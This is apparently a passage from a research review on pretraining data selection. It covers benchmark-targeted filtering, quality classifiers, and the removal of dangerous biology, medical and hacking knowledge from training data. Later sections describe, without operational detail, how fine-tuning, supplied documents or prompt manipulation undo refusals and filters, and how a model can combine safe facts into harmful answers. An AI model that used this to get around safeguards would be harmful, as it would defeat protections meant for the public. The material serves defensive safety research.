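| HumanEval (coding) | 87.2 | 83.8 | 75.7 |
| TyDiQA (reading, nine languages) | 68.8 | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| SQuAD (reading, English) | 87.4 | 90.2 | 66.3 |
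| Average | 74.7 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

Selecting examples for difficult chat requests produced the best chat model but lowered scores on almost every other test. The largest losses were on the two reading tests, which ask for a short answer taken from a passage. These losses may be due more to longer answers than to worse reading, but a developer who measured only chat would not have noticed them.

The same procedure had seemed to work on the Tülu 2 pool. Data selected for Arena Hard gave an average of 50.4, almost as high as the 50.9 from selecting for all seven tests, and Ivison and colleagues concluded that a high-quality validation set yields data that also works for unseen tasks. The newer pool and model gave the opposite result, so a developer would have to repeat the check for each new combination of pool, model and target.

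## Benchmark-targeted pretraining and its effect on other tasks

LESS chooses fine-tuning examples that suit a particular task. Developers can try the same in pretraining, but the pool holds billions of documents, far too many to compute LESS's gradients for. Mizrahi and colleagues, in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, tested a simpler method called BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), which keeps the web pages most similar to benchmark questions. BETR clearly improved scores on those benchmarks. On other benchmarks, it did worse than DCLM's general quality filter and, in one of two experiments, no better than no selection.

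### What quality classifiers select

Developers commonly filter web text with a *quality classifier* trained to tell "good" documents from ordinary web pages. For DCLM's classifier, the good examples are the Reddit answers and instruction data described earlier. The bad examples are random web pages (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026). According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), many of these pages are well formed, so the classifier may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality.

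Many people assume that a filter like this finds web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier ranks a page x by a ratio:

r(x) = p_good(x) / p_web(x)

p_good(x) is the probability of such a page among the good examples, and p_web(x) is its probability on the web. Suppose physics explanations make up 4% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, while friendly chat makes up 20% of the good examples and 10% of the web. The ratio p_good(x)/p_web(x) is then 40 for physics and 2 for chat, so a strict filter keeps the physics and drops the chat, even though chat is five times as common among the good examples.

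Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered by classifiers that used different sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with every set of good examples except ARC-Easy itself, the loss on those examples fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the good examples than no filter did. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing bad pages.

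Another reference set was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy, while a model trained on the 1% of web pages that a classifier scored as most similar to the set reached 53.8%. No reference set was best on every task, so developers still have to decide which tasks they care about.

### How BETR ranks web pages

BETR replaces the hand-picked good examples with the benchmarks themselves. It uses only their training questions, and models are then tested on different ones. It has four steps:

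1. Join each benchmark question to its answer, and use an embedding model to turn these texts and 10 million sampled web pages into lists of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
2. For each benchmark question, rank all the sampled pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it gets for any question.
3. Train a small classifier to tell the top 10% of these pages from the rest.
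4. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the highest-scoring pages, up to 10% of all tokens.

The classifier in step 3 saves compute. The main experiments used more than 14,000 benchmark questions, and comparing each one with billions of pages would be impractical.

BETR's use of the best rank in step 2 matters a good deal. Suppose page A ranks 50th for one question, 2 millionth for a second and 5 millionth for a third, while page B ranks 20,000th for all three. BETR selects page A over page B because page A has one close match. A rule that averages the logarithms of the ranks would select page B, which is loosely related to all three questions. In a test with seven-billion-parameter models, the best-rank rule gave an average score of 62.2 and the averaging rule 58.2. Representing each benchmark by one average point, instead of by its individual questions, also lowered the score,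 to 59.5.

A page reached the top 10% only if it was among roughly the 200 closest of the 10 million to at least one question. Its similarity to that question was still only about 0.5, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. This suggests that the selected pages are mostly on related topics and are not copies of the questions.

Mizrahi and colleagues tried skipping BETR's ranking step and training a classifier to tell benchmark questions directly from web pages. This classifier was more accurate than BETR's (99.5% versus 75.6%), but the resulting language model was worse, scoring 59.7 compared with 62.3 for BETR. Exam questions are easy to tell from web pages by format alone, so this classifier probably learned little about which pages contain useful content.

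### Gains on the targeted benchmarks

Mizrahi and colleagues used two non-overlapping sets of benchmarks. The first, Core, has ten standard benchmarks covering school science and exam knowledge (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ and MMLU), trivia (TriviaQA and WebQuestions), and everyday reasoning and language (HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and Lambada, which involves predicting the last word of a passage). The second has 39 benchmarks, including arithmetic, law school admission questions and reading comprehension.

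The selected data came from two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb contains 24 trillion tokens of web text. Nemotron-CC contains 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rewriting web pages. Both pools had already gone through basic cleaning, so "no selection" below refers to cleaned data rather than the raw web.

Altogether they trained over 500 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. For each dataset they fitted curves that predict accuracy from training compute, then compared how much compute different datasets needed to reach the same accuracy. If one dataset needs half as much compute as another, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

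When BETR targeted Core, its multiplier on Core over DCLM's classifier was 1.8 on the first pool and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. Its multiplier over Nemotron-CC's own quality filter was 2.8. Its multiplier over no selection was 4.7 on both pools.

These multipliers correspond to modest differences in accuracy. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the first pool averaged 66.5 on Core when BETR selected the data and 64.8 when DCLM's classifier did. That gap is still much larger than the variation between runs, since ten repeats of a shorter BETR run had a standard deviation of 0.24.

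The gains also varied by task. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over no selection was 10.4 for ARC-Easy but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. This could explain the difference, since a page about photosynthesis can contain the answer to one of ARC-Easy's science questions, while pronouns appear in nearly all text.

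### Targeting one benchmark at a time

Mizrahi and colleagues also aimed BETR at each Core benchmark separately and trained seven-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens of the selected text. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the model aimed at that benchmark did best. On Lambada it tied with the model aimed at WinoGrande. These are some of the scores, along with those of a model trained without selection:

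| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | Lambada | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 56.1 | 27.4 | 71.2 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 68.2 | 15.6 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 56.9 |
| Lambada | 53.1 | 26.2 | 75.5 | 25.5 | 52.1 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 | 58.7 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

Targeting HellaSwag didn't lower the model's MMLU score, which was 28.7, compared with 27.4 without selection. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, since MMLU questions have four options. More relevant text would have raised the score much more. Targeting HellaSwag did lower the TriviaQA score, from 33.7 to 15.6, and targeting MMLU lowered the Lambada score from 71.2 to 59.2.

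Some gains spread to related tests. Selecting data to target ARC-Easy raised the MMLU score to 48.1, probably because both test factual knowledge. But five of the ten single-target models scored lower on average across Core than the model trained without selection. Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses, and the resulting model ranked between first and fourth on every benchmark.

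### What happened on the other benchmarks

Aiming at ten varied benchmarks might be expected to produce a model that is good in general. To test this, Mizrahi and colleagues measured the larger models, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, on both sets of benchmarks:

| Selection method | Core, first pool | Other 39, first pool | Core, Nemotron-CC | Other 39, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
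| Nemotron-CC's quality filter | – | – | 65.7 | 47.7 |
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at Core | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the other 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

On both pools, the model aimed at Core ranked first on Core but only third on the other 39 tasks. On the first pool, it did no better on those 39 tasks than the model trained without selection. A developer who looked only at Core would have concluded that it was the best model overall.

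This may be because Core has little mathematics or formal logic beyond some of MMLU's 57 subjects, while 15 of the other 39 benchmarks test symbolic problem solving. On the first pool, the Core model averaged 20.8 on those 15, compared with 22.5 without selection and 23.4 with DCLM's classifier. Those 15 benchmarks account for about half of the Core model's total shortfall against DCLM's classifier. The Core model did improve in some areas, such as language understanding, where its average rose from 44.2 to 47.7.

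The comparison with DCLM's classifier is not quite neutral, because the 39 benchmarks come from DCLM's own test suite and some of them may have influenced which examples its developers chose as good. That would help explain why the classifier almost matched the version of BETR that explicitly targeted those benchmarks. The comparison with no selection avoids this problem, and its result depends on the pool.

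Mizrahi and colleagues also did no repeat runs for the 39 benchmarks, so the difference between 46.4 and 46.3 cannot be distinguished from noise. They did not test whether any of these differences persist after post-training.

### Why more targets helped

Selecting data to target the 39 benchmarks outside Core gave higher Core averages than no selection on both pools, with a compute multiplier of about 3 over no selection. This is good evidence that targeted selection can improve tasks it doesn't target, although some of the 39 closely resemble Core tests. For example, OpenBookQA has elementary science questions much like those in ARC.

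This model did worse on some tasks, which the average does not show. On the first pool, it scored 58.3 on HellaSwag, compared with 60.5 without selection, and 79.4 on PIQA, compared with 80.7. Its multiplier on PIQA was 0.5, so it needed twice as much compute as a model trained without selection for the same score.

To see how much variety mattered, Mizrahi and colleagues put the 39 benchmarks in two random orders and targeted the first 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, then all 39. Core scores stayed flat up to five targets and then rose steadily, with both orders and on both pools.

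The likely reason is the range of pages that the targets bring in. BETR always selects the tenth of the pool that best matches its targets. In one of the orders, the first five targets were a law school logic test, a reading test, a language identification task, graduate-level science questions and simple arithmetic. Few pages about household tasks or trivia would be among the best matches for any of these. Each added benchmark brings in another kind of page, which makes it more likely that some of the pages help with Core. The number five probably isn't significant, since the experiment tested nothing between five and ten targets.

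Targeting prestigious sources was much less useful than targeting benchmarks. BETR's Core average was 60.9 when it targeted the 39 benchmarks, but 55.9 when it targeted Wikipedia, about the same as the 56.0 without selection. Targeting GitHub lowered the average to 52.3. The good examples from DCLM's classifier gave 60.2, and a collection of mathematics exercises gave 60.4, both close to the benchmark result. The question-and-answer format may partly explain these higher scores, but Stack Exchange has that format too and gave only 56.3.

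DCLM's classifier and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks also produced models with nearly identical average scores, although only 32% of their top documents overlapped. The methods therefore did not appear to be converging on the same "high-quality" pages.

### Goodhart's law or leaked questions?

Mizrahi and colleagues see the reversal as an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Earlier work on data filtering raised the same idea. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) tightened a quality filter while keeping the amount of training text constant. Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao argued that a classifier's score is only loosely related to quality, so a very strict filter increasingly selects text for features unrelated to quality.

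Test-set contamination would be a simpler explanation for BETR's results. If the pool contains copies of the test questions, a search for similar text will find them, and the model can memorise the answers. Scores would then rise only on the targeted benchmarks, which is roughly the observed pattern.

Quality filtering can make leaked benchmark questions more common in training data. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French models, tested how quality classifiers ranked 35 benchmark items hidden in a large document collection. DCLM's classifier put every hidden MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, leaked questions become about 20 times as common in the training data.

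Two checks suggest that leakage explains little of BETR's gain. Aiming BETR at the test questions gave a Core average of 62.4, while aiming it at the separate training questions gave 62.3. If BETR worked by finding copies of particular questions, the first score should have been clearly higher. Mizrahi and colleagues also removed passages that shared word sequences with the test questions, and the average fell only from 62.5 to 62.3, which is within the noise.

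The second check can't detect a leaked question that has been reworded, so Mizrahi and colleagues did not clean Nemotron-CC, which has 1.9 trillion rewritten tokens. But the reversal also appeared on the first pool, which they did clean.

So the models probably did improve at the kinds of task in Core. Whether Goodhart's law applies to the rest of the result depends on the comparison. On Nemotron-CC, selecting data to target Core raised the average on the other 39 benchmarks by 3.5 points over no selection, more than the 2.6 points it added on Core. Core was still useful for judging whether selecting data was worthwhile, but not for predicting which of several good methods would produce the best general model.

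Researchers usually use such benchmarks to make that decision. For example, *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) proposes another way to match data to tasks and tests it on six benchmarks, four of them in Core.

### Independent tests

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a report on a system for cleaning web text, compares several classifiers within the same pipeline. BETR's classifier gave an overall benchmark score of 53.8%, and one trained on DCLM's good examples gave 51.4%. This supports the claim that targeting benchmarks raises scores on them, but a single overall score is little evidence about other abilities.

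Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, repeated the more important test. They used BETR to select pretraining data for seven benchmarks, then tested the models on those seven and four others. BETR again raised the average score on its targets and lowered it on the other four.

Their own selection method did not have this drawback. It ignores meaning and word order, and only matches word frequencies. For each word w, let Q(w) be its frequency in the benchmarks and P(w) its frequency in the training text. The mismatch is

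−Σ Q(w) · log P(w)

This is the loss of a very crude language model that knows how common each word is and nothing else. The method drops the documents that do most to increase the mismatch and keeps 20% of the collection. The largest models in the comparison with other selection methods had 3.3 billion parameters and trained on 70 billion tokens. These are their accuracies with text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages:

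| Selection | Seven targeted benchmarks | Four others |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.8 | 44.9 |
| Importance resampling | 62.8 | 43.4 |
| Word-frequency matching | 64.6 | 45.6 |

Importance resampling, an older method that matches training data to a target using short word sequences, lowered the average on the other four benchmarks without improving the targeted ones. Word-frequency matching improved the targeted benchmarks without harming the rest. It also beat BETR on the targeted benchmarks in three of four comparisons. Targeting some benchmarks therefore doesn't have to hurt performance on others, at least on average across the four untargeted benchmarks and with collections already filtered for quality.

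The success of such a crude method also raises doubts about what the benchmark gains mean. These tests usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. A model trained on more text with the benchmark's vocabulary may score higher without being any better at the subject. Kim and colleagues think benchmark scores reflect both familiarity with the wording and real ability, but they can't say how much each contributes.

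Leaked benchmark questions could account for up to about a sixth of the gain from word-frequency matching. On text from DCLM, the method gained 4.1 points on the targeted benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The gain fell to 3.4 points when the researchers removed documents that shared 13-word sequences with the benchmarks and trained again.

Targeting helps little when the pool already matches the target. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) describes further training of a small model, TinyLlama, with the target and the pool drawn from the same mathematical web text. The selection methods averaged between 14.3 and 17.5 on eight benchmarks, compared with 17.2 for the whole pool and 16.4 for a random subset, so no method had a consistent advantage. Selection could help when the target differed from the pool.

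### How strict the filter should be

All of the main BETR experiments kept the top 10% of tokens. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried 3%, 30% and 100% on Nemotron-CC, and found that the best share grew with the amount of compute. They fitted the formula

share kept, in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A run with 16 times as much compute should therefore keep twice as large a share. The formula gives 4% for 10²⁰ operations and about 22% for 10²³. Among the four shares they tested, the best were 3% and 30%, respectively.

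Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that small models need closely relevant text, while larger ones can learn from noisier, more varied text. The difference isn't due to large models running out of text, since none of these runs repeated any.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, offer a more precise version of this idea. They analyse a simple linear model that has to learn several unrelated tasks but has room for only r independent patterns. If each task needs one pattern, the error beyond unavoidable noise is

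σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + …

where σ_j measures the importance of the j-th most important pattern. If three patterns have importances of 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for two has an extra error of 1² = 1, and a model with room for three has none. Importance depends partly on how common a task is in the training data. A small model trained on unfiltered text therefore uses some of its limited room on common junk, and filtering frees that room. A large model has enough for everything.

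Another study went further than the BETR study. It applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. A 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample never matched the loss it reached with four of the five filters. Adding pages with their words in random order eventually improved even the 330-million-parameter model, although a model can learn only which words appear together from such pages.

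The result depends on having little text and a lot of compute. DCLM's full filtering process left only 2% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, so a long run repeats the same pages hundreds of times. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would beat training on a lightly filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less. Filtering should remain useful for a long time, even if their long extrapolation is right.

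The evidence for BETR's particular formula is weaker. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share grew more slowly, with an exponent of 0.14, and the prediction for 10²³ operations was 10%. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model at 6.6 billion parameters and only trained it for longer, the best share did not move from 10% to 30%. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the models used to fit the curves were trained with less than 10²² operations.

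Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers, several model sizes and several training lengths. They found no clear trend beyond the noise, and suspect that the BETR result is partly due to extrapolation. But their models, which had at most 1.3 billion parameters, may have been too small to show the pattern. A developer could reasonably expect a larger model to tolerate a milder filter, but would have to find the right threshold by experiment.

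## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Developers can filter web pages to improve a model's abilities, as in the previous section, but they can also do it to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject. Such a model should be of little use to someone who wants to misuse it, even if they get past its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea on weapons-related biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Filtering removed much of the targeted knowledge and barely affected the models' other abilities. It did far less to stop a model from using the same knowledge when someone put it in the prompt.

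### Why filter before training

Developers usually handle dangerous knowledge in post-training, by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the parameters. This is a particular problem for *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer, undid safeguards added in post-training. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is meant to keep the model from learning it, so that there is nothing for fine-tuning to recover.

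O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for truly dangerous information in their experiments. WMDP-Bio is a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology related to biological weapons. Its creators had also collected about 24,000 scientific papers containing this kind of knowledge and 66,000 on general biology, which gave the researchers labelled examples of what to remove and what to keep.

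### A two-stage filter

The filter first applies a cheap test to every document and then, optionally, a slower test to the few that fail it:

1. A blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the relevant papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which reads the flagged documents and decides which ones to remove.

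Almost all the labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same knowledge also appears on the web in lectures, news and exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite papers in those forms, and they added ordinary web pages that a larger model had labelled.

In a test that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The share of false alarms is probably much higher in real pretraining data, where relevant documents are rarer than in the test. The blocklist alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. With a classifier set to remove only documents it scored as more likely relevant than not, filtering removed 0.9%.

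O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The *strong* filter used only the blocklist in both stages. The *weak* filter used only the blocklist in pretraining but added the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents, compared with 9.4% for the strong filter. A third version used both the blocklist and the classifier in both stages, and this filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. All the models, filtered or not, trained on the same number of tokens.

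### What the models lost

Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random choice. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without the question. They also tested the model on a slightly different set of questions without showing it the four options together. For each question, they calculated the probability it assigned to each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

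| Test (% correct) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Both steps throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| Targeted biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Lambada | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| HellaSwag | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 | 55.4 |

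The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the second measure, but on the multiple-choice test they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining advantage could come from knowledge that slipped through the filter or from clues still present in the cleaned test's answer options.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions about science. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points on questions about the targeted biology, so the gap stayed about the same.

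General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely affected it. The weak filter's seven-point gain on Lambada is probably not a real benefit, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 51.9 for the unfiltered model. Four general benchmarks also provide little evidence about more specialised losses. The targeted knowledge has legitimate uses, so a filtered model would also be less helpful to someone working on vaccines.

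The main weakness of the experiment is that even the unfiltered model had learned little. It scored only 11 points above chance on the second measure, while Llama 3.1 8B, a popular open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 46.3%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. A stronger model may still learn useful fragments of the dangerous knowledge despite the same filter.

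O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the relevant papers so that the advanced biology was wrong, then mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the targeted questions. They suspect that even false text helps a model pick up on clues in the test if it uses the right vocabulary. Kim and colleagues' word-frequency experiments, described in the previous section, raised a similar worry about benchmarks in general.

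### How long the gap lasted

To see how easily the knowledge came back, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-Bio papers. This was a demanding test because the benchmark's questions came from the same body of papers. The longest runs had 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens.

The filtered models learned from this but still ended up scoring below the original unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers tested *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing when it deals with a dangerous subject. That protection wore off quickly, and even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid it. The same kind of fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' scores on the targeted biology.

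EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study, sets a modest standard for success in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*. It counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score stays below the unfiltered model's, and it does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. The longest fine-tuning runs used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can almost certainly do it for thousands.

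The researchers think finding suitable text would be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. This is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much text or expertise an attacker would need, so there is no firm estimate of how much protection to expect in practice.

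### When the knowledge is in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of relevant papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model with it. Filtering therefore offers much less protection when a model can search the web, because it could find such text itself.

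Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at answering questions from a supplied abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no model in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

The 2025 paper played down this problem in a footnote, arguing that a person with a search engine could find the information without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) took that back in a post on the forum LessWrong. He writes that he knows how to program but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments. A model can likewise help someone who already has the relevant documents work out what to do with them. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture of data filtering". He calls filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models and expects even aggressive filters to stop working as models become more capable.

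The same limitation can be useful for models that a company keeps on its own servers. The company could train a model without the sensitive knowledge and give it a database of that knowledge only when it works for a trusted user, such as a vaccine laboratory.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is blunt, as the blocklist's many false alarms show. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the tokens related to the unwanted knowledge. They use medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and try to preserve everything else, including the rest of biology.

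Suppose a 1,000-token article about a footballer includes 40 tokens on his knee surgery. A document filter must either discard the 960 harmless tokens too or let the model learn from the 40 medical ones. A token filter can filter out only the medical tokens. Models can learn even from small passages like this. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

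They tried two versions. *Loss masking* gives medical tokens zero weight in the loss, as in the token weighting described in the first section. *Removal* also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model might still learn something from the medical words in its input. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

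People could not label billions of tokens by hand, so the method builds up the labels in stages:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, helps to identify medical tokens in a sample of text. Ideally each feature responds to one recognisable kind of content.
2. A small classifier learns to reproduce those labels.
3. The classifier labels the whole training collection, which takes only a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

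Imperfect labels make the filter less effective, but Rathi and Radford found that a developer can partly compensate by removing tokens even when the classifier is less sure. This removes more medical text, but also more harmless text. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers also improved on weak labels.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models with 521 million parameters on text from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A good filter should give a high loss on medical papers and a low loss on other biology papers. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on the biology papers than document filtering.

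### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. They measured this by the *compute slowdown*. If a filtered model trained with compute C has the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with compute C′, the slowdown is C / C′.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. When models are trained with the best balance of size and data, training compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. The smallest model Rathi and Radford trained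 had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating to smaller models. Token removal's advantage over document filtering is large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

A growing slowdown does not mean that larger filtered models know less medicine than smaller ones. Suppose, in suitable units, that the medical loss is C^(−a) without a filter and C^(−b) with one, where b is smaller than a because the filtered model learns medicine more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

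C′ = C^(b/a), so the slowdown is C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by ten. But the filtered model's medical loss, C^(−b), also keeps falling. The slowdown measures how far the filtered model lags behind an unfiltered one, while the danger depends on what the filtered model can do. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better at larger scale is therefore compatible with O'Brien's expectation that it will fail for very capable models.

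Loss on medical text is also a somewhat biased measure here, because token filtering directly stops the model from being trained to predict medical words. So Rathi and Radford gave their largest models some instruction tuning and asked them questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When the models wrote free-form answers to ordinary health questions, a language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a weaker effect. The token-filtered models were also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning on medical text as a model treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

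Medicine is a convenient test subject because it is common on the web and has many benchmarks. Dangerous knowledge is probably rarer and harder to separate from legitimate science. The largest model in the study is also tiny by current standards.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since applied data filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company chose to limit the model's offensive hacking skills amid growing fear that autonomous AI will make cyberattacks easier.

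Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which may matter for an attack that needs many steps to succeed in a row. But the filtered model still did far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which scored 33%.

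The most likely reason for the modest drop is that the filtering came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that Moonshot's new release is built on the same base model as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning. If that is right, the base model had already learned from whatever its pretraining text contained about hacking, and removing material from the later stages could not undo it. O'Brien and colleagues, in contrast, filtered the data from the start of pretraining.

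Government tests support the idea that the base model already had relevant skills. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Moonshot used a different test, so the scores are not comparable, but K3 clearly knows something about attacking networks if it can complete half the steps.

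Another reason may be that attacking software draws on the same abilities as finding and fixing faults in it, and Moonshot was training the new model to be a better programmer. Removing examples of attacks would then take away only part of what the model needs to attack software. Answering the WMDP-Bio questions mostly requires particular facts, which are easier to isolate. To find out how much each factor contributes, Moonshot would have to train a new base model without the material and give it the same post-training.

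The score of 81% also doesn't show how long the reduction would last. According to Maier, the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and they would have only a 9.5-point gap to close.

### Harmful answers from safe text

A reader who replied to O'Brien's announcement of *Deep Ignorance* objected that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from general science, and that the only way to prevent this would be to damage its grasp of science or its ability to reason. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) showed a simple version of this in an artificial world.

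Li and colleagues use invented facts about which drugs, or pairs of drugs, lead to which health effects. Each effect is either safe or unsafe, and a text can state a fact forwards, from the drug to its effect, or in reverse, from the effect to a drug. They treat a text as harmful only if it starts from an unsafe effect and names a drug that causes it, so a warning that a drug has a dangerous side effect counts as safe.

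They trained models of 135 million parameters on different versions of this world and taught them to refuse harmful questions. All of the models refused direct requests. The table shows how often they gave harmful answers under more pressure, and how well some of them answered safe questions:

| Training text | Harmful answers, manipulated in use | Harmful answers, after harmless fine-tuning | Safe questions answered correctly |
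|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | 73.5% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mentions of unsafe effects removed | near 0% | near 0% | 53.9% |

The model in the first row was never trained on a harmful statement. But its training data included the dangerous effects of particular drugs, along with safe examples of drug-to-effect facts being reversed, and the model combined the two. Language models are useful elsewhere because they generalise in this way, and a filter that looks for harmful statements one at a time cannot prevent it.

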